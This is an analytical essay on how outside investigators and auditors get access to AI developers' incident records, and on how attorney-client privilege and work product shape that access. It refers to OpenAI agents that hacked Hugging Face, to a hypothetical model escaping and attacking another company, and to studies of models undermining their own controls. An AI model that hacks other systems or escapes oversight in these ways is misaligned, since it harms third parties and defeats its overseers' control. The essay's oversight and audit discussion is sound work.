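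OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. A regulator who receives both should not treat the outside report as confirmation of OpenAI's.

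### The dismissal of three safety employees

About five weeks later, it became public that three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had been dismissed, allegedly for sharing confidential information with evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's side of it.

OpenAI's public account was less specific. A spokesperson said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the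 company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three alleged OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that the company has repeatedly denied this.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said, as Forlini reported. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been talking to people outside the company about industry-wide commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept managers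 informed.

In Wang's explanation, which did not involve evaluators, an executive had given her access to an email account so she could help with recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

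The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, and the letter is the employees' own defense. The two sides disagree even about whether there was a clear rule to break, since OpenAI refers to established procedures while the employees describe policies that were still changing.

That uncertainty is a problem for any investigation that relies on interviews, because a company cannot review an engineer's answers in advance as it can a document. An engineer who does not know the rules may repeat a lawyer's advice to an evaluator, or may refuse to discuss ordinary facts for fear of losing her job. The dismissals probably make the second mistake more likely, whatever the reasons for them. An access agreement could give employees written permission to discuss what the model did and which safeguards failed, but not what the company's lawyers advised.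 It could also name someone they can ask about doubtful cases, and bar the company from punishing them for answers that stay within those limits.

Wang's description, if accurate, also shows how easily direct access can go wrong. She had permission to use the account for one purpose but came across a sensitive message because the software did not separate the two inboxes. An outside evaluator with an employee's login could open a lawyer's email in the same way. Wang said she reported the mistake almost immediately, and an access agreement should require evaluators to do the same.

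### Longer assessments inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, employee discussions, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

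| Term | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Transluce, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Six weeks |
| Models | No access to the main model involved | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and a message log | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Requests for more | OpenAI decided | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answers |
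| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Safety case documents set out a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to use. They are more likely than transcripts to contain a lawyer's comments, because developers write them partly to justify a decision. Transluce describes its access as "privileged," meaning special access to models rather than legal privilege.

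Two of Transluce's terms would be useful in other agreements. First, if OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce will disclose the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions. Readers will then know something about what the assessors did not see, which they could not learn from the August redaction statement. Second, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so somebody outside the company's management will be able to compare them with the public version. Disputes over access can go to the same committee, though it is hardly neutral because it is part of OpenAI's governance.

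OpenAI also screens individual assessors for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, though it gives the company some influence over who examines it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay can prevent attackers from exploiting a weakness, but it doesn't protect legal advice that an assessor has already read.

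Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under "scoped rules of access," they will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this meta-transparency and considers it essential to the pilot.

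Many safety researchers were disappointed by the program. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the program did not meet Altman's pledge but welcomed it because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors.

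Protecting privilege could justify only a small part of the gap between the pledge and the pilots. If a developer withholds only its legal department's material, an assessor can still see most of what an engineer can see. A developer that also withholds test results or refuses access to a model needs another reason, such as trade secrets or security, and should have to state it.

### Audits required by law or promised to the government

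The August investigation and the pilots depended on OpenAI's consent. Illinois will partly change this from 2028, when SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer with a duty to be audited must let an auditor in, but that duty alone does not entitle the auditor to see every file. *Upjohn* suggests that courts will not read a general audit requirement as abolishing privilege. If so, a developer could withhold the liability memo from its auditor, as it could from a regulator. It could not withhold the test logs as privileged, and an auditor who did not get them could report that the company had limited the audit. Financial auditors do this when a client withholds records they need, and the threat of a qualified report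 gives the client a good reason to cooperate.

Illinois has a narrower attorney-client privilege than the federal courts. In *Consolidation Coal Co. v. Bucyrus-Erie Co.* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court declined to follow *Upjohn* and limited the privilege to a "control group," roughly top management and the advisers whose opinions management relies on. An engineer's answers to her company's lawyers about a failed safeguard might therefore be privileged in a federal investigation but not in an Illinois state court, though work-product protection might still cover some of them. A developer preparing for an Illinois audit should not assume that records it labels privileged in a federal case will also be privileged in Illinois.

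If the audit report goes only to the company, the company can act on criticism before anyone else hears of it. If a state office also receives the report, the company has a stronger reason to review what the auditor reads, because that office could become its opponent in a lawsuit. The auditor's working papers need their own rule because they may summarize records that never appear in the report, and a regulator might later ask the auditor for the papers. Whether giving a record to the auditor waives privilege is a separate legal question.

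The White House accord of September 2026 relies on promises rather than legislation. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may therefore sign their first audit contracts before the standards exist. Those contracts will have to specify what the auditors may open, who gets their findings and how to handle legal advice, and later auditors will probably start from the same terms.

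OpenAI presents its November program as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If so, a company can meet those commitments while deciding every request for further access itself. The accord would then guarantee that an outsider is present, but not that the outsider sees any particular record.

### Proposals for deeper access

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by rigor. They define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The scale would let readers distinguish a six-day visit from permanent oversight, even if both are called an "independent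 audit."

METR proposes that investigations answer questions such as which models took part in an incident, under what conditions and with what safeguards active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already provided their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026.

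A more modest approach is to make evaluators state the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Disclosing these conditions makes it harder for a company to take credit for an independent assessment while hiding its limits, though it can't give evaluators access to records the company withholds.

The deeper an auditor's access, the more the agreement needs a specific rule for legal advice. An auditor who only runs tests on a model will rarely see any, but one who has to check whether managers deceived the public must read their messages to each other, and some of those will include lawyers. The company's right to edit the final report is then not enough to protect the legal advice. Excluding every message that mentions a lawyer would defeat the audit, so someone has to sort the records before the auditor reads them.

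### Redaction before publication and withholding before access

Suppose OpenAI had given the August investigators a lawyer's memo on its liability for the hack. OpenAI's right to redact would have kept the memo out of the published report. But three outsiders would already have read it, and it might have influenced the rest of their investigation. Their notes might mention it, and an agency such as the FTC, whose inquiry already includes METR, could demand those notes.

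A privilege claim takes effect earlier, because the company withholds and logs the memo before the investigators start reading. They still know the memo exists and can dispute the claim.

Redaction before publication is better suited to trade secrets. A description of how OpenAI trained its model does the most damage if competitors read it, so the company can show it to three investigators under a confidentiality agreement and remove it from the public version. The limit of thirty snippets worked this way. The investigators read the raw reasoning in full, and the limit restricted only what they could quote publicly.

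A right to redact anything non-public is also much wider than privilege. OpenAI did not have to show that a passage contained legal advice, and no judge or special master reviewed its redactions. Such a clause protects ordinary facts too much, because a company could use it to remove an embarrassing test result that it would have had to give to a regulator. It also doesn't protect a lawyer's memo enough, because people have already read the memo.

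Wijk and colleagues could write their summary statement because they had seen the passages that OpenAI redacted, but investigators who never see a withheld report cannot tell readers whether it would have changed their conclusions. A neutral reviewer could partly fill this gap by reading the withheld records and stating, without revealing the legal advice, whether they contain important facts about the incident that the investigators could not get elsewhere. If they do, the company could supply those facts in a separate document.

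An access agreement can use both withholding and redaction if it applies them at separate stages. Before giving access, the company would withhold only records it claims are privileged, and would list each one. Before publication, it could redact trade secrets and security details, labeling each redaction with the reason. A redaction labeled "legal advice" would then show that the first step had missed a record, and the investigators and the company could find out why.

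## Deciding which safety records are privileged

If an access agreement lets a developer withhold only privileged records, someone has to go through the incident folder and decide which records are privileged. Most of these decisions are easy, but courts disagree about how to treat records that a company made partly for legal reasons and partly to run its business.

### A sorting test

A reviewer can ask these questions about each record:

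1. Is it a confidential communication between the company and its lawyers (or people assisting them), or does it reveal one? If not, skip to question 4.
2. Did the writer want to get or give legal advice? If not, skip to question 4.
3. If the writer also had a business purpose, was the legal purpose important enough for the court that would hear a dispute? If so, attorney-client privilege applies.
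4. Did the company prepare the record because it expected litigation, and would the record otherwise have looked substantially different or not existed? If so, work-product protection applies.
5. Has the company lost the protection, for example by showing the record to an outsider or by seeking the advice to commit a fraud?
6. Can the reviewer black out the protected part and release the rest?

If neither protection applies, the record goes to the investigator. As in *Sports Direct*, each attachment needs its own answers. The privilege log should explain the answer to question 3 or 4, since a challenger will want to test that reasoning.

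The table applies the test to ten typical records, assuming that a US federal court would hear any dispute. (In the EU, an in-house lawyer's advice may get no protection.)

| Record | Starting decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Release | The company tests its models anyway |
| Agent transcript | Release | The software records it whether or not a lawyer is involved |
| Engineer's message copied to a lawyer | Release, except any request for legal advice | Copying a lawyer is not asking for advice |
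| Lawyer's notes of an interview with an engineer | Withhold | They record a confidential talk held to prepare legal advice |
| Root-cause report ordered by outside counsel | Uncertain | The company may have needed the same report anyway |
| Routine security audit supervised by the legal department | Release | Supervision by lawyers does not change its purpose |
| Board memo on the incident | Release, except the legal advice | Directors need most of it to run the company |
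| Draft regulatory filing | Withhold drafts sent to lawyers for advice | The regulator gets the final version |
| Safety case with a lawyer's comments | Release without the comments | Engineers wrote the text to justify a technical decision |
| Employee's chat with a public chatbot about liability | Release | No lawyer took part |

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes a case about routine audits. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a data breach in 2015, claimed privilege over its technology audits from the two previous years. The court called the audits "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and rejected the claim, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them. A developer that tests every model before release will have the same difficulty claiming privilege over its evaluation scores.

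A test can be privileged if lawyers order it for their own use. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a ruling that protected a technical consultant's communications with lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's, because the lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether Arby's met a payment-card security standard. If a developer's outside counsel hired a testing firm solely to learn whether a safeguard satisfied a statute, the firm's results might be privileged too. The privilege would not cover scores the developer's own engineers had already recorded.

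Whether the engineer's message is privileged depends on its wording and its recipients. If she tells six colleagues that monitoring failed for two hours and copies a lawyer, the company should release the message. If she adds a sentence asking whether the law requires a report, the reviewer can black out that sentence. If she writes only to the lawyer, describing the failure so that he can advise on the reporting deadline, the whole message is probably privileged, although an investigator can still ask her about the failure.

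### Records with two purposes

Federal appeals courts disagree about question 3. The D.C. Circuit gave the more generous answer in a case about Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a defense contractor. Harry Barko, who had worked for KBR, alleged in a 2005 lawsuit that the company and its subcontractors had inflated costs and taken kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq. He asked for the files of KBR's earlier internal investigation into the same allegations. The trial judge read the files privately and ordered KBR to hand them over. The judge reasoned that KBR would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice, because Defense Department rules required contractors to investigate possible wrongdoing.

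The D.C. Circuit vacated the order. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, Kavanaugh (2014) wrote that a court often cannot identify one primary purpose when a company had two, and should not try. The privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even if a regulation required it. The privilege applied even though non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, because KBR's lawyers had directed them. It also did not matter that nobody had expressly told employees that the purpose was legal advice.

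The D.C. Circuit's test helps AI developers, which have to look into an incident before they can report it under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the test, that duty alone would not make their lawyers' investigation files available to an investigator. Kavanaugh admitted that the privilege can keep critical evidence from a court, and noted that Barko could still pursue the underlying facts.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applies the stricter test, asking whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication. A company and a law firm had withheld certain communications from a grand jury. A judge ruled that the primary purpose of these communications was to get tax advice, not legal advice, and held them in contempt. They asked the appeals court to protect any communication made "because of" a need for legal advice, which is the test for work-product protection. *In re Grand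 Jury* (2022), an amended version of a September 2021 opinion, rejected that looser test, which the judges feared would encourage companies to add "layers of lawyers to every business decision."

The two tests may conflict less often than their wording suggests. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in Kavanaugh's reasoning but left open whether to adopt it in a later case. It thought the choice would matter only in close cases, such as when the legal and business purposes were equally important, and noted that KBR's case concerned an internal investigation rather than tax work. Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021) notes in a later update that the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the question and heard argument in January 2023. The Court then dismissed the case without deciding it.

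A board memo written after an AI incident could easily be one of these close cases. Suppose the general counsel writes four pages on whether to delay a model's release, giving equal space to the legal and engineering risks. In Washington, D.C., the company could probably withhold the memo. A federal judge in San Francisco might decide that the directors mainly wanted business advice and protect only the passages on liability. In a case under California's own privilege law, the court would look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, which Schwarcz and colleagues describe as a more liberal approach.

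During the first review, the company often does not know which court will hear a dispute. It is safer to apply the generous test to the doubtful passages, mark them on the log as having two purposes, and release the rest immediately. A neutral reviewer can then apply the correct test to the short list of marked passages.

Although companies cannot immediately appeal a privilege ruling, KBR obtained a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order correcting a lower court's clear error, less than four months after the judge told it to produce the files. The judge later ordered disclosure again on other grounds, and the D.C. Circuit vacated those orders in August 2015 (Wilkins, 2015). By then, the dispute over one investigation's files had lasted 17 months.

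### What happened to data-breach reports

The root-cause report is the hardest of the ten records to sort. Courts have not yet developed a body of case law on root-cause reports about AI incidents, but they have ruled repeatedly on data-breach reports, which companies commission in much the same way.

In 2019 Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first. Customers who sued the bank asked for the report, and in May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it. A district judge upheld the order on June 25, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's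 Incident Response Report* (2020).

The court asked whether litigation was the driving force behind the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without it. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists the facts that decided the case. Mandiant had worked for the bank for years, and its existing contract covered the same services as the new agreement with Debevoise. The bank had recorded Mandiant's retainer as a "business-critical" expense, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* quotes the court as saying that putting the work under counsel's direction "did not alter the business purpose."

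Hogan Lovells prefers the approach in KBR's case, under which an investigation can have business reasons and still be protected. The criticism has some merit, but the district judge considered only work-product protection, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*, whereas KBR's case concerned attorney-client privilege. A developer should therefore assert both protections when it has grounds for both, and explain each separately on the log.

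Two rulings in 2021 denied work-product protection to investigators' reports. In the first, a client sued the law firm Clark Hill after a hack exposed the client's information. The firm said it had run one investigation for business reasons and another for litigation, but it could not show that the business investigation had produced a separate report. It had also shared the report it said was for litigation with its IT staff and the FBI. In the second, Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, had hired investigators to find out whether a breach had happened. A company that does not yet know whether anything went wrong will struggle to show that it expected a lawsuit. The investigators had also sent their report directly to Rutter's, which the court took as a sign that the report's main purpose was not legal, as Schwarcz and colleagues explain.

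Some companies have kept such reports secret. Experian gave its internal response team only a redacted version, and a court ruled that the report was protected. After the retailer Target's 2013 breach, one investigation met the payment-card industry's requirements and another helped Target's lawyers, and a court ruled that the second was protected.

An AI developer whose model has attacked another company can show that it expected a lawsuit more easily than Rutter's could. But it still has Capital One's problem, because it would need to know why the model escaped even if nobody sued. If the lawyers' report is the only account of the causes, a court may well treat it as an ordinary engineering document. As with incident filings, the developer would do better to put the facts in an engineering report and the lawyers' analysis of liability in a separate document.

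Preserving the raw logs also helps a developer protect its lawyers' report. Customers suing over a breach can rarely show a substantial need for a protected report when they already have the event logs and network diagrams. A developer that hands over complete transcripts early therefore has a better chance of withholding the report.

### How privilege changes the investigation

Companies also respond to these rulings by writing less down. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with people who deal with data breaches, including forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers. None of the lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the security firm not to write one. One lawyer said about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator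 estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

Several lawyers were especially reluctant to ask for a report when the victim's security had been very poor, so the most instructive incidents may be the least documented. When investigators did write reports, lawyers edited them heavily. One lawyer's guidelines banned adjectives and adverbs, and a former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, reasoning that if a company adopted only three of nine, a future plaintiff could call it negligent for ignoring the other six.

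The lawyers' precautions affected the investigations. Many lawyers preferred a security firm that had never worked for the client, because a court was more likely to protect its report, but such a firm had to learn the client's systems during the emergency. Some lawyers required every email and call to include outside counsel. One investigator said short-lived evidence could disappear while investigators waited for lawyers to pass on a request.

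Regulators had mixed success in getting information. One said it rarely obtained reports, often because nobody had written them, though it could usually tell from a phone call whether a company had broken the law. A state insurance regulator did better because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's license. New York's AI office may have similar leverage through its disclosure statements.

The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show how common any of these practices is. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, and they took notes instead of recording the conversations. Some interviewees also had a commercial interest in the findings. Investigators sell follow-up work, and one lawyer dismissed many of their recommendations as marketing. Even so, the finding about missing reports is fairly convincing because lawyers described the same habits that the investigators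 complained about.

Privilege had much less effect on security tests before a breach. Most interviewees thought companies would keep testing even though courts rarely protect the results, because preventing an attack matters more than the legal risk. Some lawyers, however, toned down alarming reports or kept them in draft. AI developers probably have an even stronger reason to keep testing, since they need evaluations to build their products. Requiring them to hand over routine scores is therefore unlikely to stop the tests, but it might make the written commentary blander, so investigators should ask for the raw results as well as the summary.

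### Claims that companies make too broadly

Lawyers can also protect too much by claiming privilege over ordinary business records. In its antitrust case over Google's search engine, the US Justice Department accused the company of teaching employees to copy a lawyer on sensitive business emails and add a request for advice. Often the lawyer never replied. Google denied acting improperly, but after the government objected, it reviewed the emails again and withdrew many of its privilege claims. A reviewer should be suspicious of a message that asks for "legal review" without a legal question and gets no answer. The message may still be privileged, because a real request for advice can go unanswered.

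When patients sued Merck over the risks of its painkiller Vioxx, the company argued that drug companies are so heavily regulated that almost everything they write has legal implications. Paul Rice, a law professor whom the court appointed as special master, examined a sample of Merck's privilege claims in 2007. He accepted that regulation makes lawyers more involved but would not treat every document they reviewed as privileged. When an employee sent a draft to lawyers, scientists and marketing staff at the same time, Rice generally concluded that the employee wanted comments from everyone and that legal advice was not the main purpose.

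AI developers will be tempted to make Merck's argument as safety statutes multiply. Reviewers can use Rice's approach to check such claims. If a safety case went to ten people for comment and one was a lawyer, the company should release the draft and withhold only the lawyer's comments.

A neutral reviewer can also save time by reading only a sample of the withheld records to estimate how many of the privilege claims are sound. If too many fail, the reviewer can order a full review. The sample has to be random, or at least include records the investigator picked, because a company choosing its own sample would offer its strongest claims.

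### When advice helps conceal wrongdoing

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from advice that a client seeks to commit or cover up a crime or fraud. It does not apply just because the client has done something wrong, since people who have broken the law are entitled to advice about it. The party seeking the records has to offer some evidence that the client intended to use the advice for wrongdoing, and a judge can then read the records privately.

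In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge applied the crime-fraud exception to Meta, in a lawsuit by the District's attorney general over harm to young users. The disputed records concerned Meta's internal research on teenagers. The judge found enough evidence that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings to limit its liability. Meta said the discussions were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling covered only the District's access to the records and did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud.

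A developer's lawyers could face a similar situation with a dangerous-capability evaluation. A lawyer who tells an engineer to replace "catastrophic" with a measured failure rate is probably improving the report. If the lawyer tells the engineer to remove the failures from a report the company is about to file with a state, and the company intends to mislead the state, the advice may lose its protection. Not writing reports at all falls between these examples. It can deprive a regulator of useful information without deceiving anyone, so the exception usually will not apply.

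The exception is unlikely to solve over-claiming, because investigators need evidence of wrongdoing before they can see the advice, and the best evidence may be in the advice itself. But if the company releases successive drafts of an evaluation and a finding disappears between two of them, the investigator has grounds to ask a judge to look at the lawyer's messages from that week.

### Chatbots, agents and internal messages

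In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff decided in *United States v. Heppner* whether a criminal defendant could keep his exchanges with a chatbot secret. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's Claude to outline his defense, without instruction from his lawyers, and later gave them the results. When FBI agents searched his home, they found about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

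Rakoff ruled that neither protection applied. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' messages, train its models on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. Work-product protection did not apply because his lawyers had not asked for the documents, which did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them. If he had entered his lawyers' advice into the chatbot, he had waived privilege over that advice.

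The ruling leaves open whether privilege can cover AI use that lawyers direct. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like an expert assisting them. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that courts may treat business versions with confidentiality terms differently. It also pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI.

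An engineer at an AI company may put her questions to the company's own model, so her words stay inside the company. That weakens the confidentiality objection, but she still has not consulted a lawyer. If the company's lawyers instead tell an agent to search the incident logs for evidence they will need in court, the agent's output could qualify as work product, though the logs would remain ordinary records. A reviewer who finds an agent transcript therefore needs to know who started the agent and why.

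The procedure in *Heppner* may be as useful to a developer as the ruling. Agents had seized the documents under a warrant, but the prosecutors agreed to set them aside unread while Heppner listed them on a privilege log. The government filed its motion on February 6, and the judge ruled from the bench on February 10. A developer can therefore claim privilege after a search but before prosecutors read the documents, and a court can rule within four days of the motion, at least when the dispute covers 31 similar documents and one legal question.

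Employees' messages to each other rarely qualify for attorney-client privilege. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, authors and publishers sought internal messages about the company's removal of pirated-book datasets. A 2025 ruling in the case, which Rakoff quotes, held that the privilege does not protect "the discussion of legal issues between two non-attorneys" who have no lawyer-client relationship. So if two engineers speculate in a chat channel about whether their company is liable, an investigator can read their messages as evidence. If one of them is passing on a lawyer's advice to a colleague who needs it, the company has a better claim to privilege, and the reviewer should look for the original advice before deciding.

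### A separate privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have asked courts to protect internal reviews even when no lawyer took part. A federal court in Washington, D.C., granted that protection in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), keeping a hospital's review of a patient's death out of a malpractice case. The argument for this protection is that staff will not criticize their own work candidly if they expect a plaintiff to read the criticism. A privilege would also let a company investigate an incident without hiring lawyers just to keep the results secret.

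Courts have mostly refused to extend the idea. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to create a privilege for professors' confidential assessments of a colleague, noting that Congress had not provided one. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. The judges thought companies had enough reasons to examine their own safety, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. The interviews about security testing before a breach support that view.

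The case for a privilege is stronger after an incident, because that is when lawyers discourage written reports. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, has proposed a broad privilege for cybersecurity work, and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has proposed one that an opponent could overcome by showing substantial need. Schwarcz and colleagues think both proposals are too broad because they would also cover routine testing. Their own proposal would protect only the response to an incident, and in return would require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis.

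For AI incidents, a legislature could protect engineers' candid discussion of what they should have done differently, while requiring the developer to disclose the transcripts, the timeline, the safeguards that were active and the technical cause. That would give engineers a reason to write down what they think. But a company might put awkward facts only in the protected discussion. To prevent this, the statute would have to list the facts that the company must disclose, no matter where it recorded them, and let a neutral reviewer compare the protected discussion with the disclosed account.

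## Letting a government filter team review first

A company can sort its own incident folder only if it does so before the government obtains the records. After a search, the government already has them, and the US Justice Department usually wants a filter team to sort them first. Appeals courts have disagreed about filter teams since 2006, though less than some of their language suggests. Their rulings have depended mostly on whether the government already held the records and whether the privilege holder could object before investigators received any.

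### How a filter team works

One detailed set of rules for a filter team comes from the search of a Baltimore law firm in June 2019. A partner there had represented a client suspected of helping drug dealers launder money, and federal prosecutors came to suspect the partner of obstructing their investigation. Judge King described the filter team in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019), the Fourth Circuit's decision in the case. The team included prosecutors, a paralegal and a legal assistant from the U.S. Attorney's office in Greenbelt, Maryland, along with tax agents, drug agents and forensic examiners. The prosecutors running the investigation worked for the same U.S. Attorney, but in Baltimore. Nobody on the filter team could have any other role in the case.

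The team's instructions were as follows:

1. Separate privileged and potentially privileged records from the rest.
2. Send the rest to the prosecutors, without asking the firm or a judge.
3. Check whether each privileged or potentially privileged record falls within the warrant.
4. Sort those that do into privileged records that redaction cannot fix, privileged records that it can, and records that may have lost their protection, for example through the crime-fraud exception.
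5. Give the partner's lawyer copies of the last two groups and try to agree on what the prosecutors may have.
6. Ask the court to decide any remaining disputes.

Step 2 causes most of the problems because the firm cannot object before the prosecutors receive a record. The filter plan for Jefferson's papers had the same weakness.

Some filter teams start work during the search. In August 2020 the FBI searched the Miami offices of Optima, a group of businesses. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion, *In re Sealed Search Warrant* (2021), investigators stopped whenever they found something that might be privileged, and separate filter agents took over. Only filter agents searched the in-house lawyer's office, where they filled three boxes and marked them potentially privileged.

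Search terms can reduce how much the team reads, but the government does not always accept them. The Baltimore firm asked the examiners to copy only emails that contained the client's name or other relevant terms, but the examiners refused. The government later argued that the terms would have shown the partner what it was looking for, and that a search might miss relevant emails.

A search can also miss privileged records. The original Optima rules required the team to set aside messages to or from a lawyer. The companies objected that this left out work product and messages between employees that pass on a lawyer's advice, and a magistrate judge agreed that the rule was too narrow. In an AI developer's incident folder, that rule would catch an emailed liability memo but might miss the security firm's report on the causes.

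### The government's reasons

The government's main argument is speed. In the Optima case, it said letting the companies review the records themselves would halt its investigation. People under investigation do have a reason to work slowly, as Representative Perry's review of his phone records suggested.

Secrecy is a second concern, because a company that sees which records interest the government may work out who is under suspicion. This concern is strongest for search terms and weaker for a review of everything the government seized, since the company already knows what was on its computers.

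Evidence may also disappear. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, for records from a government contractor accused of leaking classified information. The two had set their messages to delete automatically after a day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of February 24. The risk of deletion is a good reason to seize a phone quickly, but it does not explain why the government should read the contents first, since an unread copy preserves the evidence, as with Jefferson's hard drives.

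The burden on courts is a more serious problem. The district judge in the Optima case thought that judges and special masters could not routinely read everything the government lawfully seizes. The magistrate judge who approved the Natanson warrant noted that it was one of 46 the government had requested that week. If even a few of those had produced tens of thousands of emails for him to read, he would have had little time for other work.

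Prosecutors also have some incentive to be careful, because if privileged records reach them, a court may make them prove that their evidence came from another source. The government relied on this incentive in the Sixth Circuit case, promising that its filter team would err on the side of caution.

### Records that the government did not yet have

The Sixth Circuit case concerned Larry Winget, who had owned Venture, a car-parts supplier that went bankrupt in 2003. Venture's new managers sued Winget and cooperated with a federal grand jury, which subpoenaed the company's records. Everyone accepted that the files in Venture's offices might include legal advice to Winget personally or to his other businesses. The government wanted a filter team to read the files first. The team would include at least one prosecutor from the same office as the investigators and at least one postal inspector.

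Chief Judge Boggs ruled against the government in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006). He wrote that the government mostly uses filter teams in "limited, exigent circumstances," when it has already seized records under a warrant. Someone then has to separate the privileged records, and a filter team protects the privilege by doing so. Winget's records were still in the company's offices, so the government didn't need to read them before his lawyers did.

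Boggs also compared the mistakes each side might make. If Winget's lawyers claimed privilege too broadly, the government could see the claim on their log and challenge it. If the filter team wrongly cleared a record, the grand jury received it and Winget had no chance to object. Boggs found the secrecy argument less persuasive, since Winget would learn little about the investigation from reading correspondence with his own lawyers.

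The court did take the risk of delay seriously. It ordered a special master to search the files for the names of Winget's lawyers and send everything without a match to the grand jury. Winget's side would then review only the matches, so most of the records could reach the grand jury without waiting for privilege disputes.

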